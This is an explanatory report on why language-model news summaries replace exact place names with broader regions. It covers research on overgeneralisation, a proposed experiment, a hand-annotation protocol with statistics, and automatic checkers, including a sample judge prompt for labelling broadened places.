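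News articles also usually name the right place, so a model rarely has a false name to correct. Background knowledge could still matter when the news is about a change. Suppose France has long had a national rule, and an article reports that Lyon alone has dropped it. A model that strongly associates the rule with France might wrongly generalise this to "France has dropped the rule".

The Slovene study found a related problem in news summaries. The smaller of its Slovene models, with about 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), often invented locations. It put many events in Ljubljana, the capital, especially when the article did not say where they had happened. The model probably filled the gap with the most likely place name, so the example is as much evidence that models favour common names as that they draw on background knowledge. However, adding a city makes a summary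 more specific, which is the opposite of broadening. Ulčar and Robnik-Šikonja observed the problem by reading summaries and did not report how often it occurred.

Another model in the same study, mBART, mostly left names out, so readers often couldn't tell who had done something or where. The two larger models the researchers examined tended to write good summaries. Both problems may therefore be less common in today's models, which are larger still.

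### Caution about being wrong

When a sentence only says where something happened, a broader place name is at least as likely to be correct as a narrower one. If training penalises false statements more heavily than vague ones, a model could learn to write "France" instead of naming a town in such sentences whenever the exact location is uncertain.

Experiments on question answering suggest that models tend to favour specific answers over broader ones. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) compiled 12,452 questions for models to answer from memory, each with correct answers at several levels of detail. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, for example, they accepted "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" or "England".

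Accepting broader answers such as "Essex" and "England" raised the models' scores only slightly, because the models usually gave a specific answer even when they were unsure or wrong. Yona and colleagues then sampled several answers to each question and had a model write down what the answers had in common. If the samples were three different dates in 1958, the final answer was "1958". Accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average. The models had often learned the broader fact even when their specific answer was wrong.

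*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) notes that models may name a city when their predictions reliably support only the country, and trains them to give the broader answer in such cases. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so they showed some caution but still gave most wrong answers without expressing doubt.

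These findings make caution a weak explanation for broadened place names, though they don't rule it out. A summariser can usually read the location in the article, whereas someone answering from memory may be unsure of a birthplace. Caution is a more plausible explanation when the article is unclear, for instance because officials and witnesses name different towns. A model could also have learned to be cautious in summaries but not when answering questions.

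### Lost limits in science summaries

There is better evidence that models widen the scope of claims when they have the original text, but it comes from summaries of science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the originals, which were abstracts for 4,300 of the summaries and full medical articles for the other 600.

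The researchers checked whether summaries turned findings about particular people into general statements (as when "23% of patients improved" becomes "patients improve"), moved results from the past tense to the present, or turned findings into recommendations. One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and omitted the doses and the 26 weeks.

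Three of the newer models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the instruction. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. For the medical articles, model summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation as summaries by experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds compared with a plain request for a summary.

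Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may be partly responsible, because they may prefer answers that sound confident and apply widely. This seems to conflict with evidence that developers often tell raters to favour specific answers. Both could be true, since "this drug is safe and effective" sounds definite even without the conditions that limit it. Replacing "Lyon" with "France" doesn't make an answer more appealing in the same way, so the explanation may not extend to place names.

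A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If broad statements were simply the most likely wording, temperature 0 should have produced more of them. Researchers could easily make the same comparison for place names.

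Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, questions the study's baseline, arguing that abstracts in leading journals are unusually restrained and that the expert summaries were written for clinicians. Readers may expect other summaries to explain what a finding means, and the study doesn't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. Grawitch also tried the study's three instructions on newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude, using the study itself as the text. The same generalisations did not reliably appear, though this was an informal test on one article.

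The objection is weaker for places. Whether a drug trial justifies a general claim is a matter of judgement, but putting a school closure in the wrong area is an error in any kind of summary. The objection is stronger for true generalisations, which suit some readers better than others.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not record changes of place. If a summary turned "patients in Lyon improved" into "patients in France improved", none of their three categories would apply. If it instead said "patients in Lyon improve", the change of tense would count, even though the place is still correct. Their results make it more believable that models drop limits, including geographic ones, from a text they can read, but their percentages can't be used to estimate how often "Lyon" becomes "France".

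### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these studies independently varied the length of a news summary, the fame of the place and the intended reader. An experiment could do this with short invented articles, each in two versions that differ only in the place name, such as Lyon and Guéret, a small town in central France. Invented events are safer than real ones because moving a real event to another town could make the article conflict with the model's background knowledge.

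The researchers would ask for summaries of 15, 50 or 150 words, for readers in the town, elsewhere in France or in Australia. Two places, three lengths and three audiences make 18 combinations, and each needs many articles and several summaries per article. Including summaries with no stated audience would also help. If models broaden place names as often in these as in summaries for readers in Australia, they are probably writing for distant readers by default.

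*Preserving What Matters* (2026) tested whether summaries would improve without a 100-word limit. The new instruction also described a different purpose and reader, so the test could not show which change caused the results.

With p as the probability that a summary broadens the place name, a simple model of the results is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·short + c·obscure + d·distant + e·(obscure × distant)

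Here "short", "obscure" and "distant" are 1 when the condition applies and 0 when it doesn't, and the analysis estimates a to e from the summaries. The last term is included because a town's obscurity may have the most effect when the reader is far away. A model might keep "Guéret" for French readers but write "France" for Australians, which could be sensible.

Two additions would cover the remaining causes. Some articles could contradict a well-known fact about the whole country, and others could leave the exact town in doubt. Some should also mention several towns, since a word limit is most likely to matter there. Each cause predicts a different pattern:

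| Cause | When broadening should become more common |
|---|---|
| Tight word limit | In shorter summaries, mainly of articles with several towns |
| Pull of common names | With obscure towns, even in long summaries for local readers |
| Learned habits | For distant readers, or when the instruction names no audience |
| Background knowledge | When the article contradicts a well-known fact about the country |
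| Caution | When the article is unclear about the town |

The 150-word summaries for people in Guéret would be especially informative because they have plenty of space and their readers know the town. If models still replaced "Guéret" with "France" in these summaries, and they replaced "Lyon" less often, the most likely explanation would be that models tend to use more common names.

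## Counting the errors by hand

To find out how often a model broadens place names, someone has to compare its summaries with the source articles, one place at a time. A newsroom or research team can do this in six steps:

1. Choose a mix of local, national and foreign stories.
2. Generate a summary of each article with fixed settings.
3. Mark every place in the summary and in the article.
4. Match each place in the summary with the place in the article that it stands for, which gives a place pair.
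5. Label each pair as kept, broadened, narrowed or swapped, and each broadened pair as true, false or unsupported.
6. Grade the severity of each change.

### Choosing articles and generating summaries

Models may treat villages differently from capitals, and a sample of national news contains few villages, so local stories need a sample of their own. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) uses a test collection of 588 articles from 78 newspapers, in which 41% of the place names refer to small local places. "Local" should mean local to the publisher's readers. The team should pick the articles in each group at random from several weeks of news, so that one storm or election doesn't dominate.

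The settings to record are the model's version, the date, the full instruction, any length limit and the temperature. Changing them partway through the count can look like a change in the model. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate one-sentence news summaries that one model had produced in different ways. The raters found 45% of summaries free of factual errors when the software always picked the most likely next token, and 32% when it picked at random among the likelier ones.

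The team should generate summaries at the same temperature that will be used for readers. A lower temperature may give steadier results, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it because this changes the behaviour under study. Generating several summaries per article also reduces random variation, but annotators' time is usually better spent on more articles. Doubling the number of articles halves the variance of the estimate, whereas a second summary of each article reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the model's random choices.

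### Marking and pairing the places

Annotators should mark plain place names, adjectives such as "French", and names inside longer names, such as "Toronto Police". In the 200 news articles that Gritta and colleagues examined, adjectives and similar forms made up about 13% of place names. Names inside longer names, together with venues and organisations that served as locations, made up another 16%. A team that skipped adjectives would miss the change when a summary turned "officials in Lyon" into "French officials".

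To form a pair, the annotator should start from the statement in the summary, find the passage in the article that reports the same thing, and take the most exact place given there. Searching the article for the summary's place name is not enough. If the headline mentions France but the gas leak is reported in Lyon, "a gas leak in France" pairs with "Lyon" and counts as broadened. "Lyon, France" is one mention and counts as kept. A region that replaces three towns forms one pair with all three. If a place in the summary corresponds to no place in the article, the annotator labels it "added".

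Suppose a newspaper prints this invented report: "Dockers in Marseille went on strike on Monday and stopped every ferry from the city. Ferries from Toulon sailed as usual. The union has no more strikes planned in Marseille." An annotator might record a summary of it like this:

| Statement in the summary | Place in the article | Pair | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockers in southern France went on strike | Marseille | Broadened | True |
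| They stopped every ferry from southern France | Marseille | Broadened | False, because ferries left Toulon |
| The union has no more strikes planned in southern France | Marseille | Broadened | Unsupported |
| Ferries from Toulouse sailed as usual | Toulon | Swapped | False |

The team fills in the truth column by asking the four questions about containment, role, wording and support from the source. It labels false and unsupported pairs separately so that it can count how many false generalisations the article contradicts.

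Fixed columns work better than free comments. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that many of the explanations annotators had written for errors in an earlier dataset were vague, and that some merged two errors into one. One annotator complained about the information on Northern Ireland, when the problem was that the source mentioned no location. In the table above, this error would appear as an empty second column.

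### What existing error schemes offer

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) had annotators judge 2,250 summaries sentence by sentence. The annotators first decided whether each sentence was factual, which the study defines as supported by the article, and chose an error type only if it was not. One type, the circumstance error, covers wrong details about an event, such as its time or location.

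In FRANK, a true generalisation never reaches the second step, where annotators categorise errors. "Dockers in southern France went on strike" follows from the article, so the annotator marks it as factual and doesn't record that the summary dropped the city. False generalisations fall into several categories. "They stopped every ferry from southern France" is a circumstance error. "France has raised bus fares", when Lyon's council did so, is an entity error, because the wrong party acts. A region with no basis in the article can be an "out of article" error. The count of circumstance errors therefore misses some false generalisations and includes other mistakes, such as wrong dates.

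Wan and colleagues instead had annotators grade severity, giving each summary sentence one star for a major error, two for a minor error and three for none. An error is major if a newspaper would have to print a correction or retraction to maintain its reputation. The first example in the instructions is a summary that puts a fire in Seattle when the article puts it in Portland. An error is minor if most readers would not notice it or would find it less important. One of the minor examples also involves places. The summary says an awards show will take place in Los Angeles and London, but the article says it will take place "virtually from" those cities.

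If a fire broke out in Portland, the summary "A fire broke out in Oregon" would get three stars, because it is true and no newspaper would print a correction. The rule is useful for false generalisations because editors already make this kind of decision, but it can't record that the summary leaves out the city.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) added grades between correct and wrong. An unsupported statement is benign if general knowledge or reasoning backs it up and a reader would accept it, and unwanted if it is clearly wrong or baseless. A statement is questionable if people may disagree about whether it contains an error.

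One of FaithBench's "unwanted" examples turns "Penguins cannot fly" into "No birds can fly", the same mistake as turning "No school in Lyon closed" into "No school in France closed". True generalisations are harder to grade. "A gas leak in France" could count as consistent with the article, or as benign if the annotator thinks the article should have named the country. It could also count as questionable, since FaithBench gives that grade to a summary that rounds a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours", which is also true but less exact. Annotators could reasonably disagree about which grade to give.

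None of the three schemes has a label for a true statement that has lost its location, so a team has to add one. A four-point scale could combine it with the rule about corrections:

- **No loss:** the summary names the exact place elsewhere, or the region groups several places that it has no room to list.
- **Lost detail:** the statement is true, but the reader can't tell where it happened.
- **Minor error:** the statement is false or unsupported, but a newspaper would probably not correct it.
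- **Major error:** a newspaper would have to correct it.

### Omitted places need their own count

If a summary consists only of "A gas leak forced 300 people from their homes", it contains no place to mark, so there is no pair to label. A model could therefore reach a broadening rate of zero by never mentioning places.

Annotators can write down where the main event happened before they read the summary, then record whether the summary keeps, changes or omits that location. They track only the main location because a long article may name twenty places, and a good summary drops most of them. Each rate is a share of the articles with a clear main location, so if 30 of 300 summaries omit it, the omission rate is 10%.

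### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a team generates 300 summaries, which contain 420 place mentions. The annotators label 63 of the mentions as broadened. Of the 63, they label 54 true, six false and three unsupported. The false and unsupported mentions together count as nine false generalisations. Two of the nine are in the same summary, so eight summaries are affected.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate | 95% interval |
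|---|---|---|---|
| Place mentions that are broadened | 63 / 420 | 15% | 11.9–18.7% |
| Broadened mentions that are false | 9 / 63 | 14% | 7.7–25.0% |
| Place mentions that are false generalisations | 9 / 420 | 2.1% | 1.1–4.0% |
| Summaries with a false generalisation | 8 / 300 | 2.7% | 1.4–5.2% |

The same nine errors can be reported as 14% or 2.1%, so a rate means little without its denominator. An editor deciding whether to publish the summaries mostly needs the rate per summary. That rate tends to rise with length, because longer summaries mention more places, so the rate per mention is fairer for comparing a ten-sentence summary with a phone notification. The rate per broadened mention measures how often broadening a name causes an error, but it falls when a model broadens more names harmlessly. Another 63 harmless cases would lower it from 14% to 7%, although readers would see the same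 nine false statements and twice as many vague ones.

The 2.1% also leaves out swapped, narrowed and added places. The full rate of location errors would include the false ones among those too.

The intervals come from the Wilson formula, where p is the observed rate, n is the denominator and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative for small samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses Wilson for yes-or-no data. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when errors are rare. If the team found no false generalisations among the 420 mentions, that formula would give an interval of exactly zero, implying that such errors could never happen. The Wilson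 interval would run from 0 to 0.9%.

Both formulas assume that the mentions are independent, but a model that writes "France" for "Lyon" once may do so again in the next sentence. Miller describes a correction for grouped data. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. The effect should be much smaller with 1.4 mentions per summary. Counting affected summaries instead of mentions avoids the problem, as long as each article has only one summary.

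The overall error rate also depends on the mix of stories. Suppose a sample contains 140 place mentions each from local, national and foreign stories, and the model broadens 35 of the local mentions, 14 of the national and 14 of the foreign. The rates are 25%, 10% and 10%, which average 15%. For a publisher whose place mentions are 60% local, 30% national and 10% foreign, the expected rate is 0.6 × 25% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%.

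### How many summaries it takes to compare two models

Miller gives a formula for the sample needed to tell two models apart. If each model writes one summary per article and their errors are unrelated, it reduces to:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true rates, and n is the number of mentions needed from each. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

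The team needs about 680 mentions per model, or roughly 490 summaries at 1.4 mentions each, to distinguish a broadening rate of 15% from one of 10%. It needs about 2,300 mentions per model, or 1,650 summaries, to distinguish a false-generalisation rate of 2% from one of 1%. A team with 300 summaries per model can therefore estimate how often each model broadens places, but it will probably miss a halving of the false-generalisation rate.

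Giving both models the same articles makes the comparison more sensitive, because some articles invite broadening from any model. Gritta and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no results of this kind. It uses only the articles on which the models differ. Suppose two models summarise the same 600 articles, and model A broadens the main location in 90 summaries and model B in 70. Both do so for 42 of the articles, which leaves 48 where only A does and 28 where only B does. The test statistic is:

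(48 − 28)² / (48 + 28) = 5.3

This is above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the difference is statistically significant. It would not be significant if the team ignored the pairing and compared 90 out of 600 with 70 out of 600.

### Measuring agreement between annotators

At least two people should label part of the sample separately, to show whether the rules are clear enough for others to repeat the count. The simplest measure is the share of labels on which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

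κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators checked 269 summary sentences for Xia and colleagues and agreed on 87% of them. Their kappa was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Kappa can be much lower when one label is rare. Suppose that two annotators each call nine of the 63 broadened pairs false, but only five of those pairs are the same. They agree on 55 of the 63 pairs, which is also 87%, but kappa is only 0.48 because most of that agreement is on pairs that neither called false. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that *PerHalluEval* (2025) uses because it is less sensitive to rare labels, gives 0.83. The plain counts are more informative than either statistic. At least one annotator called 13 pairs false, and both called only five false.

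Some disagreements are predictable, and a written rule can settle many of them in advance:

- **Dropped directions.** If "eastern South Sudan" becomes "South Sudan", one annotator may see the same country and another a larger area. The second reading fits the definition of broadening. Software also stumbles here: in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, one program took the phrase to mean the state of Eastern Equatoria.
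- **The wrong region.** "Oxfordshire" in place of "Wimblington" could be broadened or swapped. Since the county is a larger kind of place, the team can call it broadened and false.
- **Places that may be actors.** The team can treat the name as an actor in doubtful cases, such as "United States is generating a lot of pollution", an example from Gritta and colleagues.
- **Vague regions.** Cases such as Kabul and the Middle East get the label "uncertain".

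Annotators will probably disagree more about severity than about the pair labels. In FaithBench, agreement on a scale similar to kappa was 0.75 for clearly consistent and clearly unwanted summaries, but 0.58 when the comparison included questionable ones. The FRANK annotators reached a kappa of 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual and 0.39 on the type of error.

The choice of annotators also matters. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 online workers to mark errors in short hotel summaries, and only 24% passed the attention checks. When experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages, 32 contained no error. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the source. Workers could easily make the same mistake with a village named once in a long article. FRANK also used online workers but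 trained and tested them first, and the majority view of three workers closely matched an expert's (κ = 0.86). Untrained workers are a poor choice, but a newsroom doesn't necessarily need specialists.

After labelling separately, the annotators can discuss their disagreements, as FaithBench's annotators did when their first-round agreement was sometimes as low as zero. The team should report the agreement from before the discussion, because afterwards the labels are no longer independent. It should also hide any automatic error flags until the discussion begins. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), reviewers who saw a model's reasons and highlighted passages sided with the model in most of its disagreements with earlier annotators. The model may often have been right, but its explanations may also have influenced the reviewers.

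## Detecting the errors automatically

Two people can label a few hundred summaries by hand, but a news site that publishes summaries all day needs software to do most of the checking. Existing methods match names, look places up in a gazetteer, test whether the article entails the summary, ask a language model or compare events. Most were designed to catch other errors, so each method misses some broadened place names or flags harmless ones.

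Two sentences are enough to compare them. Suppose that this is the whole article:

> A water main burst in Lyon on Monday night. Every school in Lyon closed on Tuesday, though schools in neighbouring Villeurbanne stayed open.

The summary reads "A water main burst in France. Every school in France closed." A good checker would pass the first sentence as a true generalisation, noting the lost detail, and flag the second as a false one.

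### Matching names

The simplest check searches the article for every name in the summary. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, turned this into a score, entity precision:

entity precision = N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

N(h) is the number of named entities in the summary, and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those that also occur in the source article. If a summary contains four named entities and three of them occur in the article, the score is 75%.

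The only name in each of the two test sentences is "France", which does not appear in the article. Both score 0/1, so the check flags both the true sentence and the false one. If the article mentioned "the third burst main in France this month", both would score 1/1 and the false sentence would pass.

The matching rule is also loose. Nan and colleagues count a match if any part of the name occurs in the article, so "Obama" matches "Barack Obama". "South Africa" would also match an article that mentions only South Sudan, because both names contain "South".

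Name matching works better for places that have no connection with the article. In one example, a summary compares coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with those in the UK, which the article never mentions.

A name that is missing from the article is not necessarily wrong, though. Human-written summaries in XSum, a standard news dataset, have an entity precision of only about 79%, largely because the "summary" is often the article's first sentence and the "source" is the rest, which may not repeat the names.

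In *Not all Hallucinations are Good to Throw Away*, Bendahman, Pinel-Sauvagnat and colleagues (2025) counted the place names in summaries of EU law written by legal experts, and found that 233 came from the source document and 342 did not. In a second collection, of French legal news, 351 came from the source and 334 did not. They treat the added names as factual because experts wrote them, and explain that experts add background to help readers. A checker that treated every unmatched name as an error would have rejected more than half of the place names in the EU summaries. However, legal summaries probably need more background than news summaries do, and the study did not count how many of the added places were broader versions of places in the source.

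Newer software still relies on this kind of matching. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, combine separate scores for names, relations and quantities. The quantity score allows for rounding, so "approximately 2.5 million" matches 2,487,000. The name score ignores capitalisation and expands acronyms, but if a summary replaces "Lyon" with "France", it counts "France" as unsupported unless the word appears in the article or in a human-written reference summary.

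### Looking places up in a gazetteer

A gazetteer can supply the missing connection between Lyon and France. The check has four steps:

1. Find the place names in the article and the summary.
2. Link each name to an entry in the gazetteer.
3. Test whether the summary's place contains the article's place.
4. Count the levels between them, such as city, region and country.

For both test sentences, the check shows that France contains Lyon. It correctly identifies both names as broadened, but it can't distinguish the true sentence from the false one. The check is more useful when the region is wrong, as when a summary puts the village of Wimblington in Oxfordshire.

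In *Beyond the Surface*, Katz, Gonen and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure to decide whether news articles were local. Their software looked up each place in Wikidata, a free database, and followed its "located in" links up to four steps, from neighbourhood to city, county, state and country. The same links can show whether one place lies within another.

The number of levels is a poor measure of distance because countries divide their territory differently. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* uses a gazetteer whose "city" level is a department in France and a local government area in Australia. Going from Lyon to France might therefore take two steps in one gazetteer and three in another.

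Linking names to the right entries is the hardest step. On a collection of local newspaper articles, the most accurate setup in the same study searched the gazetteer from large areas down to small ones. It found the right country for 87% of place names but came within 161 km (100 miles) of the right location for only 45%. Without the large-to-small search, the same software found the right country for 53%. An older program trained to predict exact locations came within 161 km for 76%. Testing whether a town is in France is therefore more reliable than testing whether it is in a particular department, but even the country is wrong for about one name in eight.

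Duplicate names cause some of these mistakes. The study reports 17.1% ambiguity in its gazetteer, with ten countries accounting for about half of the cases. Katz and colleagues handled duplicates by choosing the place with the largest population, which is risky for local news. They note that Alabama and California each have a Hollywood. If an Alabama newspaper reports a fire in the local Hollywood and the software picks the Californian one, a correct summary that says "Alabama" will look wrong. The newspaper's own location and the other places in the article are better clues than population.

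Some articles never name the place. A report about the Dolphins, for example, may not say that the team plays in Miami. Software that looked only for explicit place names identified 41% of the articles that editors had tagged as local. Adding Wikidata raised the share to 63%, and an early version of ChatGPT reached 79% without Wikidata.

A language model may be better than a gazetteer at identifying which place an article means, but it is a less reliable source of geographic facts. Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, asked three models for the positions of named places. The average error was 215–333 km, which is enough to put a place in the wrong country. When the models were given a description of a place and the coordinates of the places mentioned in it, the average error was 36–92 km. *RULEBREAKERS* (2024) found that the city-country pairs models most often got wrong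 tended to be less well known. It therefore makes sense to use a model to identify the place and a gazetteer to look up the regions that contain it.

### Entailment checkers

An entailment checker takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and computes the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither. The software compares each summary sentence with passages from the article and combines the results.

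The checker should report entailment for the burst main, provided it has learned that Lyon is in France. It should report a contradiction for the school closures, but only if it also takes into account the open schools in Villeurbanne and has learned that Villeurbanne is in France. A checker that compares one sentence at a time can miss the contradiction. If the gazetteer is used to add "Lyon and Villeurbanne are in France" to the premise, the checker doesn't need to have learned any geography.

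Whether a checker catches these errors also depends on its scoring formula. Katwe and colleagues compared their software with two entailment scores. One is the probability of entailment, and the other is 1 minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over the summary's sentences. Suppose a checker gives "Every school in France closed" a probability of 0.10 for entailment, 0.05 for contradiction and 0.85 for neither. The first formula gives 0.10, which is a clear warning, but the second gives 0.95. The first is therefore the better choice for a newsroom that wants to catch unsupported statements.

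Automatic checkers are known to have difficulty with words such as "every" and "no". MED, a test set that Yanaka and colleagues published in 2019, contains sentence pairs in which one sentence replaces a word in the other with a broader or narrower one. Most standard models of the time did much better where a broader word keeps a true sentence true than where it might not. Newer models are far more capable, but a high average score on ordinary sentence pairs still doesn't show that a checker handles "every" correctly.

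Linguists disagree about some words, such as "only" and "many" (*Selection Shapes the Boundary*, 2026). "Many schools in Lyon closed" could mean a large number of schools, in which case many schools in France closed as well. It could also mean a large share of the city's schools, which may be a tiny share of France's. No checker can determine which meaning is intended without more context.

A team can test its own checker with little work by reusing the nine sentences about Lyon's schools from the table of quantifiers. Filling in 50 pairs of cities and countries, including little-known towns, gives 450 tests. The right answer is "entailed" for three of the nine sentences, so a checker that always answered "entailed" would get a third of the tests right. The team should therefore report the score for each quantifier separately.

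The team also needs sentences such as "Lyon raised bus fares", in which the name stands for the council. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) lists part-whole relations and names that stand for something else among the categories in specialised entailment tests, so the team may be able to reuse some existing test sentences.

### A language model as judge

A model judge is a language model that receives the article, the summary and instructions for assessing the summary. It can check geography, quantifiers and the role of a place name together in one step, but the result depends heavily on the instructions.

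*GraphProfiler* (2026), a privacy study, has a judge compare a true location with a predicted one and answer "yes", "no" or "less precise". "Italy" for Turin is "less precise", so "France" for Lyon would be too. The label is useful for detecting lost detail, but the judge compares only the places, so it would give both test sentences the same label.

The judge in *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a study of dialogue summaries, assesses whole sentences. It is instructed to count a generalisation as "no error" if it follows from the transcript, and it has a separate category for a wrong time or location. Under these rules, the sentence about the burst main should pass and the one about school closures should fail, but nothing would show that the first sentence had omitted the city.

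Other instructions could encourage broader names. The judge in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) chooses the better of two summaries and is instructed that a good summary is "not overly specific". This might lead a judge to prefer "France" to "Lyon".

The following prompt asks about truth and detail separately:

```
Check one sentence of a news summary against the source article.

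1. Copy each place name in the summary sentence.
2. For each one, copy the passage in the article that reports
   the same thing, and the most exact place it gives.
3. Using the list of places below, state whether the summary's
   place contains the article's place.
4. State whether the summary's place name gives a location,
   names an actor, or sets the area for a rule, figure or ranking.
5. Assume that everything in the article is true. Describe one way
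   in which the summary sentence could still be false, or write "none".
6. Choose one label for each place name:
   SAME         the summary keeps the exact place
   TRUE         broader place, and the article supports the sentence
   FALSE        broader place, and the article contradicts the sentence
   UNSUPPORTED  broader place, and the article does neither
   OTHER        narrower, different or added place
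   UNSURE       the article or the region is ambiguous

Use no outside knowledge about the event.

Places: [containing regions from the gazetteer]
Article: [full text]
Summary sentence: [one sentence]
```

For "A water main burst in France", the answer to step 5 should be "none" and the label should be TRUE. For "Every school in France closed", the answer should mention Villeurbanne and the label should be FALSE. That label should instead be UNSUPPORTED if the article doesn't mention Villeurbanne.

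Step 5 adapts a test from *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*. The benchmark's judge decides whether a text reveals a personal attribute for certain by checking whether the text could also be true of someone without that attribute. Looking for a counterexample should make a judge less likely to approve a sentence just because it sounds similar to the article.

LLM judges still make mistakes. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models score news summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the scores for 320 of them with experts' ratings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. On whether the summary was consistent with the article, alpha was 0.64 for Google's Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Both models had about 27 billion parameters, and larger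 ones may do better.

Haldar and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a model judge's choice between two summaries can depend on their order, their style and whether it wrote one of them. It's therefore safer to use a judge other than the model that wrote the summary, and to have it assess one sentence at a time instead of comparing two summaries.

A judge can also give the same summary different scores on different runs. Haldar and colleagues avoided this by calculating an average from the probabilities that the model assigned to the five possible scores:

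score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

They then rounded the result to the nearest whole number, which makes the score repeatable but not necessarily correct. A team using labels instead of scores can compare the probabilities of the labels and send close cases to a person.

The study also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes before it answers. With these classifiers, agreement with the experts on consistency rose from 0.53 to 0.69 for Qwen 3.5 but fell from 0.64 to 0.56 for Gemma 3. The method may be worth trying for a team that runs an open model and has expert labels to train on, but it doesn't reliably improve agreement.

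### Comparing events and their places

Another method compares a summary with its article event by event. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (You, Touileb and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 33 Norwegian news articles, using three human-written summaries of each article and summaries by six language models.

Their software first extracts events from each text. An event has a type, such as an arrest, and participants or details, each with a role, such as victim or place. The software then computes the percentages of the summary's event types, roles and details that also occur in the article, and averages the three. Two details count as the same if a program that compares meanings gives them a similarity above 0.7. You et al. describe this threshold as a rule of thumb that needs more testing.

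The event types in their summaries include attacks, elections and trials, but nothing that fits a burst main or a temporary school closure. Suppose that the software did recognise both, and that the similarity of "Lyon" and "France" was below 0.7. It would produce these results:

| Summary sentence | Event type | Roles | Details | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A water main burst in France | 1/1 | 1/1 (place) | 0/1 | 67% |
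| Every school in France closed | 1/1 | 2/2 (what closed, place) | 1/2 | 83% |

The false sentence scores higher than the true one because "every school" matches the article, which makes up for the mismatched place. If the similarity between "Lyon" and "France" were above 0.7, both sentences would score 100%.

The Norwegian results also suggest that a low score doesn't mean a summary is wrong. The human-written summaries averaged 81.2% overlap with the articles, lower than the average for any of the six models (83.7–89.9%). The human writers may have reworded details more freely, or the software may have extracted some events incorrectly.

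The scores are therefore unsuitable for judging broadened names, but the extraction step is useful. It can match "France" in the summary with "Lyon" in the article because both fill the place role of the same event. This automates finding the source passage for a statement, the slowest part of hand labelling. A gazetteer lookup can then replace the similarity threshold to check whether one place contains the other.

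### Measuring lost detail

None of these methods measures how much vaguer the summary has become. A simple way is to compare the populations of the region and the place:

lost detail in bits = log₂(population of the region / population of the place)

Lyon has about 520,000 inhabitants and France has about 68 million, or about 131 times as many. Each doubling of the named area's population counts as one bit of loss, so replacing "Lyon" with "France" loses about 7 bits. Replacing "Lyon" with "Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes", the surrounding region, loses about 4 bits, and going from there to "France" loses another 3. Replacing "Lyon" with "Europe" loses about 10.5 bits.

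Unlike a count of levels, this measure doesn't depend on how many layers of government a country has, though it does depend on where the boundaries are. If the starting point is the wider Lyon metropolis, with 1.4 million people, "France" loses only 5.6 bits.

The measure also ignores several things that matter to readers:

- **Truth.** Both test sentences lose 7 bits.
- **What readers know.** "Cambridgeshire" in place of "Wimblington" counts as a loss even for readers who know only the county.
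- **The rest of the summary.** If another sentence names Lyon, readers may have lost nothing.
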